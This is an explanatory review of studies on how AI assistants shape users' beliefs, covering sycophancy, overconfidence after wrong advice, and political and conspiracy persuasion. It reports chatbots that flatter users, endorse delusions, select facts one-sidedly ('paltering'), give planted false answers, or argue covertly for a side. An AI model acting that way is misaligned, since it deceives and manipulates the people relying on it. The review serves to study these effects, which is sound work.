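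A factual sycophant in the two-fact model would, by coincidence, also support the user 62% of the time if π were 0.5 and equal numbers of users took each side. At that π, only users who were already about 92% sure of the falsehood would become more confident in it on average. The comparison is rough, because a bot with more facts to choose from would reach 62% at a lower π and have a different confidence threshold.

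No single figure describes how sycophantic a model is. According to *PARROT* (2025), four kinds of sycophancy tested in an earlier benchmark, including taking the user's side in a dispute and accepting a delusion, were only weakly correlated (below 0.3). *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that the 11 models it tested affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did.

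Testers can check for one-sided evidence by looking at the whole conversation. One of the ten rules Pulipaka and colleagues use to mark conversations covers this. In their example, a manager suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, but also has records suggesting that the colleague was overloaded. An assistant fails if it treats the missed deadline as proof and dismisses the records.

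### Users who expect the slant

In the two-fact model, users drift away from the truth on average only if they mistake selected evidence for a random sample. Suppose a user knows that the bot is always sycophantic and never lies. A fact that agrees with them should then move their log-odds by only 0.27 instead of 0.405, because the bot would probably have found one anyway. A fact that disagrees should move them by 0.81, because the bot would report it only if both facts went against them. A user who updates this way drifts towards the truth on average from any starting point, including below 29%.

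The naive user's drift away from the truth therefore depends on the mistake. The no-progress result also depends on it, because a user who knew that the examples came from their own hypothesis would learn nothing from them and have no reason to become more confident. The informed user's remaining risk comes from not knowing how sycophantic the bot is and from bad luck.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether real users are misled, using about 1,500 American adults. Each faced ten of the 30 decisions, which included splitting money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill and sharing cash with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, or after talking for a few minutes with a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT or with a more sycophantic version. If one-sided evidence strengthens people's existing views, those who lean in opposite directions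 should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted this.

The two sides moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations after talking to the ordinary chatbot. With the more sycophantic one, where 77% of the considerations were supporting, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. So sycophancy cancelled the movement towards agreement but didn't reverse it. Most of the decisions had no right answer, so moving closer together on them doesn't mean that people's beliefs became more accurate. In the seven that had one, people who used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors than those who decided alone.

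Conlon and Schwardmann think that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose two people estimate a quantity at 40 and 60, and an assistant's best estimate is 50. The assistant shifts its answer 6 points towards each person's estimate, telling one 44 and the other 56. Each person then averages their own estimate with what they believe the assistant's to be. If both know about the shift, they correct for it and move to 45 and 55. If neither knows, they move to 42 and 58, still closer together than they began. They move apart only if the shift they fail to notice is more than half the original gap, which here means more than 10 points.

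People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less. This is consistent with users learning from experience to discount flattery, but the two groups may differ in other ways. In a trial described in the next section, prompting an assistant to be sycophantic did not change what users learned.

This explanation depends on the assistant's message always containing its honest estimate plus a slant of roughly predictable size. A factual sycophant's reply is harder to correct for, because the user sees one fact and doesn't know what the bot left out. Conlon and Schwardmann's model also has only one message, so it leaves out how a reply changes what the user says next.

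### Short tasks and long conversations

The conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment lasted four minutes at most, and the number puzzle had three rounds. Both were much shorter than the 100-round simulations and the weeks that some people have spent talking to a chatbot about one idea. Participants also had little reason to defend their first view in the tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identities are involved.

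Personal quarrels may be one case in which true statements lead a user to a false belief. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports experiments with 1,604 people in which sycophantic models made participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted these models more and rated their replies more highly. But as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, the experiments compared these models with an AI instructed not to be sycophantic, so they don't show whether people would have been better off without AI.

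Chat logs from people who developed delusions give some idea of what happens over longer periods. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. In the logs behind *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted these conversations better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. Chandra and colleagues assume this kind of mutual influence. But because these logs come from people who developed delusions, they can't show how often ordinary users spiral. Much of what the chatbots told them was also flattery or falsehood, whereas the factual sycophant uses only selected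 facts.

In the number puzzle and both mathematical models, the user learns only from the bot, but ordinary users also have other sources. When the bot has two facts to choose from, the tipping point for the naive user talking to a fully sycophantic but factual bot is 29%. It falls to about 8% if the user also reads one randomly chosen fact in a newspaper each round, the same effect as halving the bot's sycophancy. People who stop reading the newspaper because the assistant is quicker lose that protection.

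## What people know, and how sure they are, after using an assistant

Most people who consult an assistant want to find something out. Researchers can test whether they succeed by measuring their beliefs before and after. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine.

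### British voters in 2024

In the four days after the general election of July 2024, Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults who were eligible to vote. About a third of chatbot users (32%), equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes this as information "directly relevant to their electoral choice", but the survey question was broader. When people were asked to pick their sources of political news from a list, 9% chose chatbots and 54% chose television. Of those who had used chatbots for politics, 87% thought the answers were accurate.

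To find out what such people learn, the researchers recruited 2,858 others for a set of randomised trials. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with 16 statements, half true and half false, on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four issues, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and rated all the statements again.

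The trial measured *belief discernment*, which is how much more strongly people agree with true statements than with false ones. Suppose someone's average rating is 4.5 for true statements and 3.5 for false ones, a gap of 1 point. After some research, the ratings are 5.0 and 3.2, so the gap has grown by 0.8. If the gap also grew by 0.2 on the issues they didn't research, perhaps because they thought harder the second time, the research accounts for the other 0.6. Someone who became more inclined to agree with everything would show no gain.

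Discernment on the researched issues rose by nearly the same amount with chatbots as with search. Research added 0.26 in log-odds (not points on the 7-point scale), which is a rise of about 30% in the relevant odds, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. But the plausible range for that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, and Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance that only differences within 0.05 of zero were negligible. The trial therefore found no sign of a difference, but a moderate one remains possible. At the ends of the range, search would be ahead by about a third of the average gain, or chatbots by half of it. Chatbot users finished sooner, in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

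In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers compared ordinary GPT-4o with two altered versions. One was told to support whatever the user already believed, and the other to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed how much people learned (a difference of 0.03, with a range from −0.06 to 0.12).

That average could hide opposite changes in different people's beliefs, as in Batista and Griffiths's model of a sycophantic bot. An assistant that argues for a random side might likewise push some people towards the truth and others away from it. So the result is good evidence that these instructions did not make people less well informed on average, but weaker evidence that they had no effect on individuals.

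Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In their own study, 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user argued against the versions' answers to factual questions, a version told to be objective was accurate 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and a strongly sycophantic version 9%. Yet people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. The objective version was more likely than the ordinary one to lower people's confidence, and people found it less respectful and less satisfying. The policy questions have no agreed right answer, so the study can't show which version left people better informed.

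Luettgau and colleagues list several limits of their trials, which covered one country, one election, four issues and short sessions with a few models, none known for extreme political bias. The chatbots mostly lacked the web search that newer ones have, and search engines now often show AI summaries above their results. The trials also don't show whether people's confidence was well calibrated, because a rating of 5 out of 7 is not a probability that anyone can check against the truth.

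### Questions the assistant gets wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, deliberately chose questions that the assistant would get wrong. They asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because people seldom write about these online. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered nearly all the questions wrong. Following advice is usually sensible when the adviser is usually right, so they used bad advice to see what people do merely because an answer is available.

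They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who each answered six questions and could always say "I don't know". In the first experiment people could query the model live. In the others they saw answers that the researchers had stored from the first. (At least one of the 18 stored answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, was in fact acceptable.) The main results come from different experiments:

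| Outcome, with no money at stake | People in the comparison | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | Second experiment | 44% | 3% |
| Answered correctly | Last three experiments combined | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | Third experiment | 29.6 | 75.9 |

The 44% is the highest figure of the five. In the other experiments, 17% to 36% of responses without AI were "I don't know", but with AI the figure never exceeded 6%. The share fell just as far when the advice appeared automatically.

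People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of their wrong answers must have replaced correct ones, not just "I don't know." In the fourth experiment, about 41% of responses were wrong without AI and 88% with it.

In the last three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. Payment made people more careful with the assistant. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and their accuracy was about 16% instead of 11%. They said "I don't know" 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among paid participants without AI. By these figures, paid participants lost about 6 cents per question with AI and about half a cent without it. In the third experiment, payment had no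 significant effect on how often people said "I don't know".

Under that payment rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone more than 50% likely to be right. Paid participants with AI were 74% confident on average in the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence. Answering was a reasonable choice at that level of confidence, and their mistake was overconfidence.

These experiments show how much damage wrong advice can do, but not how often assistants give it. Three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered the same film questions correctly, though all three failed to name the car in an Italian comedy. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually right.

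### How good the advice has to be

A rough calculation shows what might happen with better advice. In the third experiment, people without AI were right 27.6% of the time and 29.6% confident, so on average they judged their own ignorance well. With AI they were right 10.0% of the time and 75.9% confident. Suppose that 90% of people end up right when the advice is right, and that their confidence doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. If the advice is right on a share *a* of the questions, the share of users who end up right is

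0.90*a* + 0.10(1 − *a*) = 0.10 + 0.80*a*

| Advice that is right | Users who end up right | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | +66 points |
| 22% | 28% | +48 points |
| 50% | 50% | +26 points |
| 82% | 76% | 0 |
| 95% | 86% | −10 points |

Access to the assistant raises users' accuracy once its advice is right on more than about 22% of the questions. This threshold is low because people knew so few of the answers beforehand. But users remain overconfident until the advice is right on about 82% of the questions.

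Applied to people's confidence in their own answers, the Brier score would be 0.20 without AI if everyone reported the average confidence. With AI, it would be worse unless the advice was right on at least about 78% of questions. People score better on this version when they recognise that they don't know something, which is useful when they could ask someone else but less useful when they have to choose.

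The 90% figure is an assumption, but it matters less than the assumption that confidence stays the same. If people felt less sure when the advice was poor, they would be less overconfident.

### Confidence that doesn't follow accuracy

An experiment with online videos suggests that people's confidence may stay much the same. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about short clips on subjects like the 2025 robbery at the Louvre. Some had only the videos. Others could also ask an assistant, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that had access to the same videos. For some of those with the assistant, it was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the third.

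Many people didn't watch the part of the video that contained the answer. Among those who skipped it in the longer videos, about 50% of answers were right without AI, 85% with the helpful assistant and around 20% with the deceptive one. When people had watched the relevant part, false advice lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 percentage points. Since people chose whether to watch, some of the difference between watching and skipping may reflect who they were or which questions they found hard.

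Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. It was slightly lower when people hadn't watched the relevant part, but it hardly changed with the quality of the assistant. People therefore couldn't tell from how sure they felt whether the assistant had misled them. They did have some reason to trust the false answers in the third round, because the answers in the first two rounds had been good.

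Some of this overconfidence may come from the assistants. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time, and that the gap widened on harder questions. A user who adopted the models' stated confidence would be overconfident by 9 percentage points on average.

Explanations may also raise confidence without adding knowledge. Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analysed 397 political conversations between people and a chatbot. When the chatbot explained more, people's confidence tended to rise, but only part of that rise was associated with signs that they had reflected on what they read. Their knowledge increased only to the extent that their messages showed active thinking, such as weighing causes or expressing doubt. The study had no comparison group without AI and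 inferred people's thinking from their word choice, so it suggests a possible mechanism but does not measure an effect.

Accuracy and overconfidence can rise together. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

### Voters with an official guide

Calibration can also improve, as a trial with Californian voters found. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions about three measures on the state's November 2024 ballot, including one to raise the minimum wage. It ran on a small OpenAI model and took its facts from the official voter guide. The researchers gave 1,463 voters either the chatbot or the guide as a web page, then paid them 20 cents for each correct answer in a five-question quiz.

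The two groups did equally well on basic questions, whose answers were on the guide's first pages. On questions that required reading further, people using the guide answered 76% correctly, compared with 89% for those using the chatbot. Average confidence was nearly the same, at about 3.2 out of 4 with the guide and 3.3 with the chatbot. Highly confident wrong answers were less common with the chatbot, at about 11% compared with 25% with the guide.

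Errors of all kinds fell by a little over half, and confident errors fell by almost exactly the same proportion. The chatbot therefore probably reduced overconfidence by preventing errors, without making people any better at noticing the errors they still made. In that case, voters would lose the benefit if the chatbot became less accurate, and might not realise it. Ash and colleagues instead interpret the reduced overconfidence as an improvement in people's ability to judge their own performance.

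In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices working on biology problems who were 100% sure of an answer averaged about 45% accuracy with a language model and 35% without one. They were better calibrated with the model but still badly overconfident.

### When the assistant is no longer there

People may answer well while using an assistant but remember little afterwards. Six days after the first quiz, Ash and colleagues invited the voters to take another, this time without the chatbot or the guide, and about 80% came back. The chatbot group did no better or worse than the guide group. A language model also rated the reasons people wrote for their voting intentions as about equal in quality across the two groups.

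In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested whether 67 people's skill at telling real news items from fakes changed over a month. Each item was a headline with a picture. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot running on GPT-4o and judged them again, then judged four new items without help.

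The chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When people started out wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and when they started out right, they kept their answer in 99%. But when they then judged new items without the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from people mistaking fakes for real items, while accuracy on real items held steady.

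The data from Rani and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that such chatbots may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. The 15-point fall appeared just after people had used the chatbot. A lasting loss of skill should also have shown up at the start of each session, before any help, but accuracy at that point fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues mention tiredness and short-term dependence on the chatbot as possible reasons for the steeper fall.

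The study also had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, so people might have got worse anyway as they lost interest. Of the 105 people who joined, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks. The study gives good reason to doubt that being corrected teaches people to spot fakes, but only weak evidence that it makes them permanently worse at it.

A chatbot's conversational style may affect how well people spot fakes later. They tended to do better after it had asked them guiding questions, and worse after it had asked how confident they were. The MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, the researchers' own summary, favours chatbots that lead users through the reasoning. This advice is plausible, but it rests on correlations for some 20 conversational strategies that the researchers did not assign at random. Users also tended to be slightly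 less accurate during conversations with guiding questions, so a company that judged its assistant by users' immediate success might remove those questions.

### Why the results differ

The experiments asked different questions, used assistants of very different accuracy, and compared their users with different groups:

| Experiment | How often the assistant was right | Comparison | Help available during the test? | Effect on accuracy |
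|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Not set by the researchers | Search engine | No, tested after research | No clear difference |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost never | No help | Yes | Much lower |
| Møller and colleagues, helpful assistant | Usually | Videos alone | Yes | Higher |
| Møller and colleagues, deceptive assistant | Under 10% of the time | Videos alone | Yes | Lower |
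| Ash and colleagues, first quiz | Usually, with the guide as its source | Voter guide | Yes | Higher on harder questions |
| Ash and colleagues, second quiz | As in the first quiz | Voter guide | No | No difference |
| Rani and colleagues, with chatbot | Always, when the researchers tested the items | Same people beforehand | Yes | Higher |
| Rani and colleagues, new items | As above | Same people in the first session | No | Lower by week four |

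Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers selected their questions. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted questions that the assistant would get wrong. Rani and colleagues removed six of their 55 news items because the chatbot had misjudged them. Ash and colleagues wrote questions that the voter guide could answer, then gave their chatbot the guide. Each choice suits the experiment's purpose, but none gives the mix of easy and hard questions that people ordinarily bring to an assistant. Luettgau and colleagues came closer by letting people research an issue as they liked, although the researchers chose the 16 statements.

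The same amount of learning can count as a success or a null result, depending on the comparison group. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help at all, in two nationally representative experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, but about as much as those who used Google. For someone who would have searched the web anyway, an assistant may save a few minutes and change little else. Someone who would not have looked at all could gain much more. There is some sign that assistants prompt such people to look things up, since about 12% of the BallotBot group went on to look up another ballot measure, against 7% of the guide group.

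Studies that test people after they stop using the assistant generally find smaller benefits. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to list arguments about a debated topic, such as school uniforms, before and after researching it. They expected chatbot users to add fewer new arguments and reason less critically than people who used a search engine, but found no significant difference in either. They also cite studies by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, which found that people developed shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web searches. A sample of 194 could easily miss a modest effect, and most people already know several arguments about school uniforms, which may have left them few new ones to add.

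Which test matters more depends on how people will use what they learn. A voter filling in a postal ballot at home can keep the chatbot open, so accuracy with the tool matters more. When talking to a neighbour, the same voter has only what they remember. *Population belief* is closer to the second case, because people pass on what they believe to others who never saw the assistant's answer.

People may learn how far to trust an assistant, but only if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports experiments in which people had five conversations about reasoning questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong in the first four. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the reliable assistant 67% of the time in the fifth and with the unreliable assistant 21% of the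 time. Without this feedback, they went along with the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48% of the time, so they showed no sign of having noticed whether their assistant was reliable.

The feedback worked mainly by lowering trust in the bad assistant. People relied heavily on both assistants at first and cut back only after they saw errors. People get this kind of feedback when they cook a bad recipe from a chatbot, but they may never get it when they ask how immigration affects wages.

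## When an assistant sets out to persuade

Political campaigns, governments and AI companies can all instruct an assistant to argue for a particular conclusion, and such assistants are good at changing people's minds. Whether this improves a population's beliefs depends partly on whether the assistants are more persuasive when the conclusion is true. True conclusions usually have more and better evidence behind them, so they may be easier to defend. In that case, more persuasive AI would tend to leave people better informed. If truth gives no advantage, the effect depends on who instructs the assistants.

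### What makes a model persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The *persuasive effect* is the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group. If the control group averages 50 at the end and the other group averages 60, the effect is 10 points.

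The leading models of early 2025 moved opinion by about 10.6 points. Conversation itself contributed to this, since talking to GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6 for reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only moderately. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. *Post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This made freely available models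 2.3 points more persuasive, but commercial ones only 0.6 points. With this addition, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Giving the models information about the participant, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.4 points on average, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each person. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, raising the effect to 10.6 points from 8.3 with the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Instructions to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than the plain instruction. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

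### More claims, fewer of them true

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of these claims, and professional fact-checkers largely agreed with its ratings on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
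|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (freely available models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3, averaged over models | −16 for GPT-4o of March 2025 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (freely available models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to make up information (one large model) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

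GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims, and a model that made as many accurate ones might persuade just as well.

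A falling share of accurate claims doesn't by itself mean that listeners learn less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, with the assistant making 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average in their experiments was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would hear about 16 true claims instead of 5, and about 7 false ones instead of 1. Whether that person ends up better informed depends on which claims they believe and remember, but the experiments measured people's opinions on the issue, not what they knew about it.

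### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people don't separate the true claims from the false. It compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI.

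AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. This comparison uses group averages, so it can't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. But participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated with the share of false claims (0.05). Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

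Most of the persuasion had faded when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

AI can also change what people do. In a separate experiment, people who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did, while those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by up to 19.7 points on average across an experiment. But changing minds and prompting action seem to require different methods. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue changed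 attitudes the most but increased signing the least, so a campaign that only wants signatures has less reason to inform people.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most political questions have no agreed right answer, so these experiments can't show whether AI persuades people more easily of truths than of falsehoods. Conspiracy theories offer a better test because most are probably false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, such as a plot behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Participants then discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

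The researchers ran one experiment with a version of the model without its safeguards, one with the standard version, and one with the standard version instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief and the average accuracy of the model's claims are both measured from 0 to 100. Another language model with web access rated the accuracy.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Accuracy of claims, for and against |
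|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 and 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 and 89 |
| Standard, accurate arguments only | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 and 91 |

In the first two experiments, the model raised belief about as well as it lowered it, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made no significant difference. None of the experiments had a group that talked to a neutral assistant, so if belief would have drifted by a point or two anyway, the two effects are slightly less equal than they look.

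The averages also obscure a difference that favours truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Small increases in belief were more common among the second group, who often came to think there might be some truth in the theory. But people thought the model's arguments were stronger when it supported the theory, and their trust in AI rose more.

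Limiting the model to accurate arguments gave truth a clear advantage. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it failed to do so. Often it began by supporting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the rest, belief still rose by about 8 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect in the second experiment. (Costello and colleagues describe this as a 67% reduction, but their averages imply a reduction of about a third.)

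In those conversations the model misled people mainly with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*. It resembles the selective reporting of the factual sycophant, except that the model was arguing for a particular conclusion. Still, a rule that applied only to the model's statements removed more than half of its power to mislead, while barely reducing its power to correct. This strongly supports holding assistants to such a rule, although the comparison is between separate experiments.

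People who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the model had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard model, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. New conspiracy beliefs can be corrected, at least when the correction comes within minutes and begins by telling people they were deceived. Someone who had a similar conversation at home might never receive a correction.

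### Quizzes with a right answer

Quiz experiments seem to show a larger advantage for truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet steer people towards the right or the wrong answer to two-option questions. People chose the answer it promoted 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% when it was wrong. With human persuaders, whom the researchers paid for success, the figures were 85% and 35%.

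But many people would have chosen the right answer anyway. If people would have got 71% of the questions right on their own, truthful arguments raised their accuracy by about 18 points, to 89%, and deceptive ones lowered it by about 17, to 54%. The gap between 89% and 46% is therefore compatible with truthful and deceptive arguments being equally persuasive.

In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, assistants arguing for the right answer were more persuasive than those arguing for a wrong one only when people had been very confident of their own answer beforehand. Someone who knows a subject well may be able to spot a bad argument. But people mostly consult assistants about things they don't know, so they have little to check an argument against.

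### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when such a conversation has to arise naturally. They built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot in some people's accounts to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them later had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

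Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point change could easily be zero (the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7), although a more sensitive measure that combined three questions did detect a small effect.

The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never came across it. When the subject did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who happened to offer more openings heard the arguments more often but did not change their minds more.

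Part of the gap comes from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. They dropped a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how long the open conversation's effect lasted. If 40% of it remained after a month, that would still be about four times the covert effect.

A determined company could probably persuade people more effectively than this chatbot did. Its instructions told it to be brief and to raise the subject at most once per conversation, and its developers had not trained it specifically to persuade. But more forceful arguments would be easier to notice. Even with this restrained version, people were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Most subjects would also give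 a chatbot fewer chances to raise them than basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose because it is relevant to everyday talk about jobs and money. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures they cite.

### Warning people first

A short warning can reduce the effect of open persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued against their political views. Some participants first read a warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their opinions by 48% and did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI. In the second experiment, also telling people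 which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

Orchinik and Rand did not test factual beliefs, so it is unclear whether a warning would help people resist falsehoods in particular. If a warning had halved both effects of the standard model in the conspiracy experiments, people would have been harder to mislead but also harder to correct. The case for a theory would have raised belief by 6 points instead of 12, and the case against would have lowered it by about 6 instead of 13. To improve a population's beliefs, a warning has to make people more discerning or reach them mainly when the assistant is wrong.

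### A rough estimate for a population

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people a persuasive assistant reaches, how far it moves them and how much of the change lasts. Luettgau and colleagues' survey supplies a figure for reach, since 13% of eligible British voters had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. Multiplying this by an effect of 10.6 points, of which 40% remains after a month, gives

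0.13 × 10.6 × 0.40 = 0.55 points

on the 100-point scale, averaged over all voters. This does not mean that 0.55% of voters change sides. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved average opinion by the equivalent of 12 points on a 100-point scale, and support for the policy by 21 percentage points.

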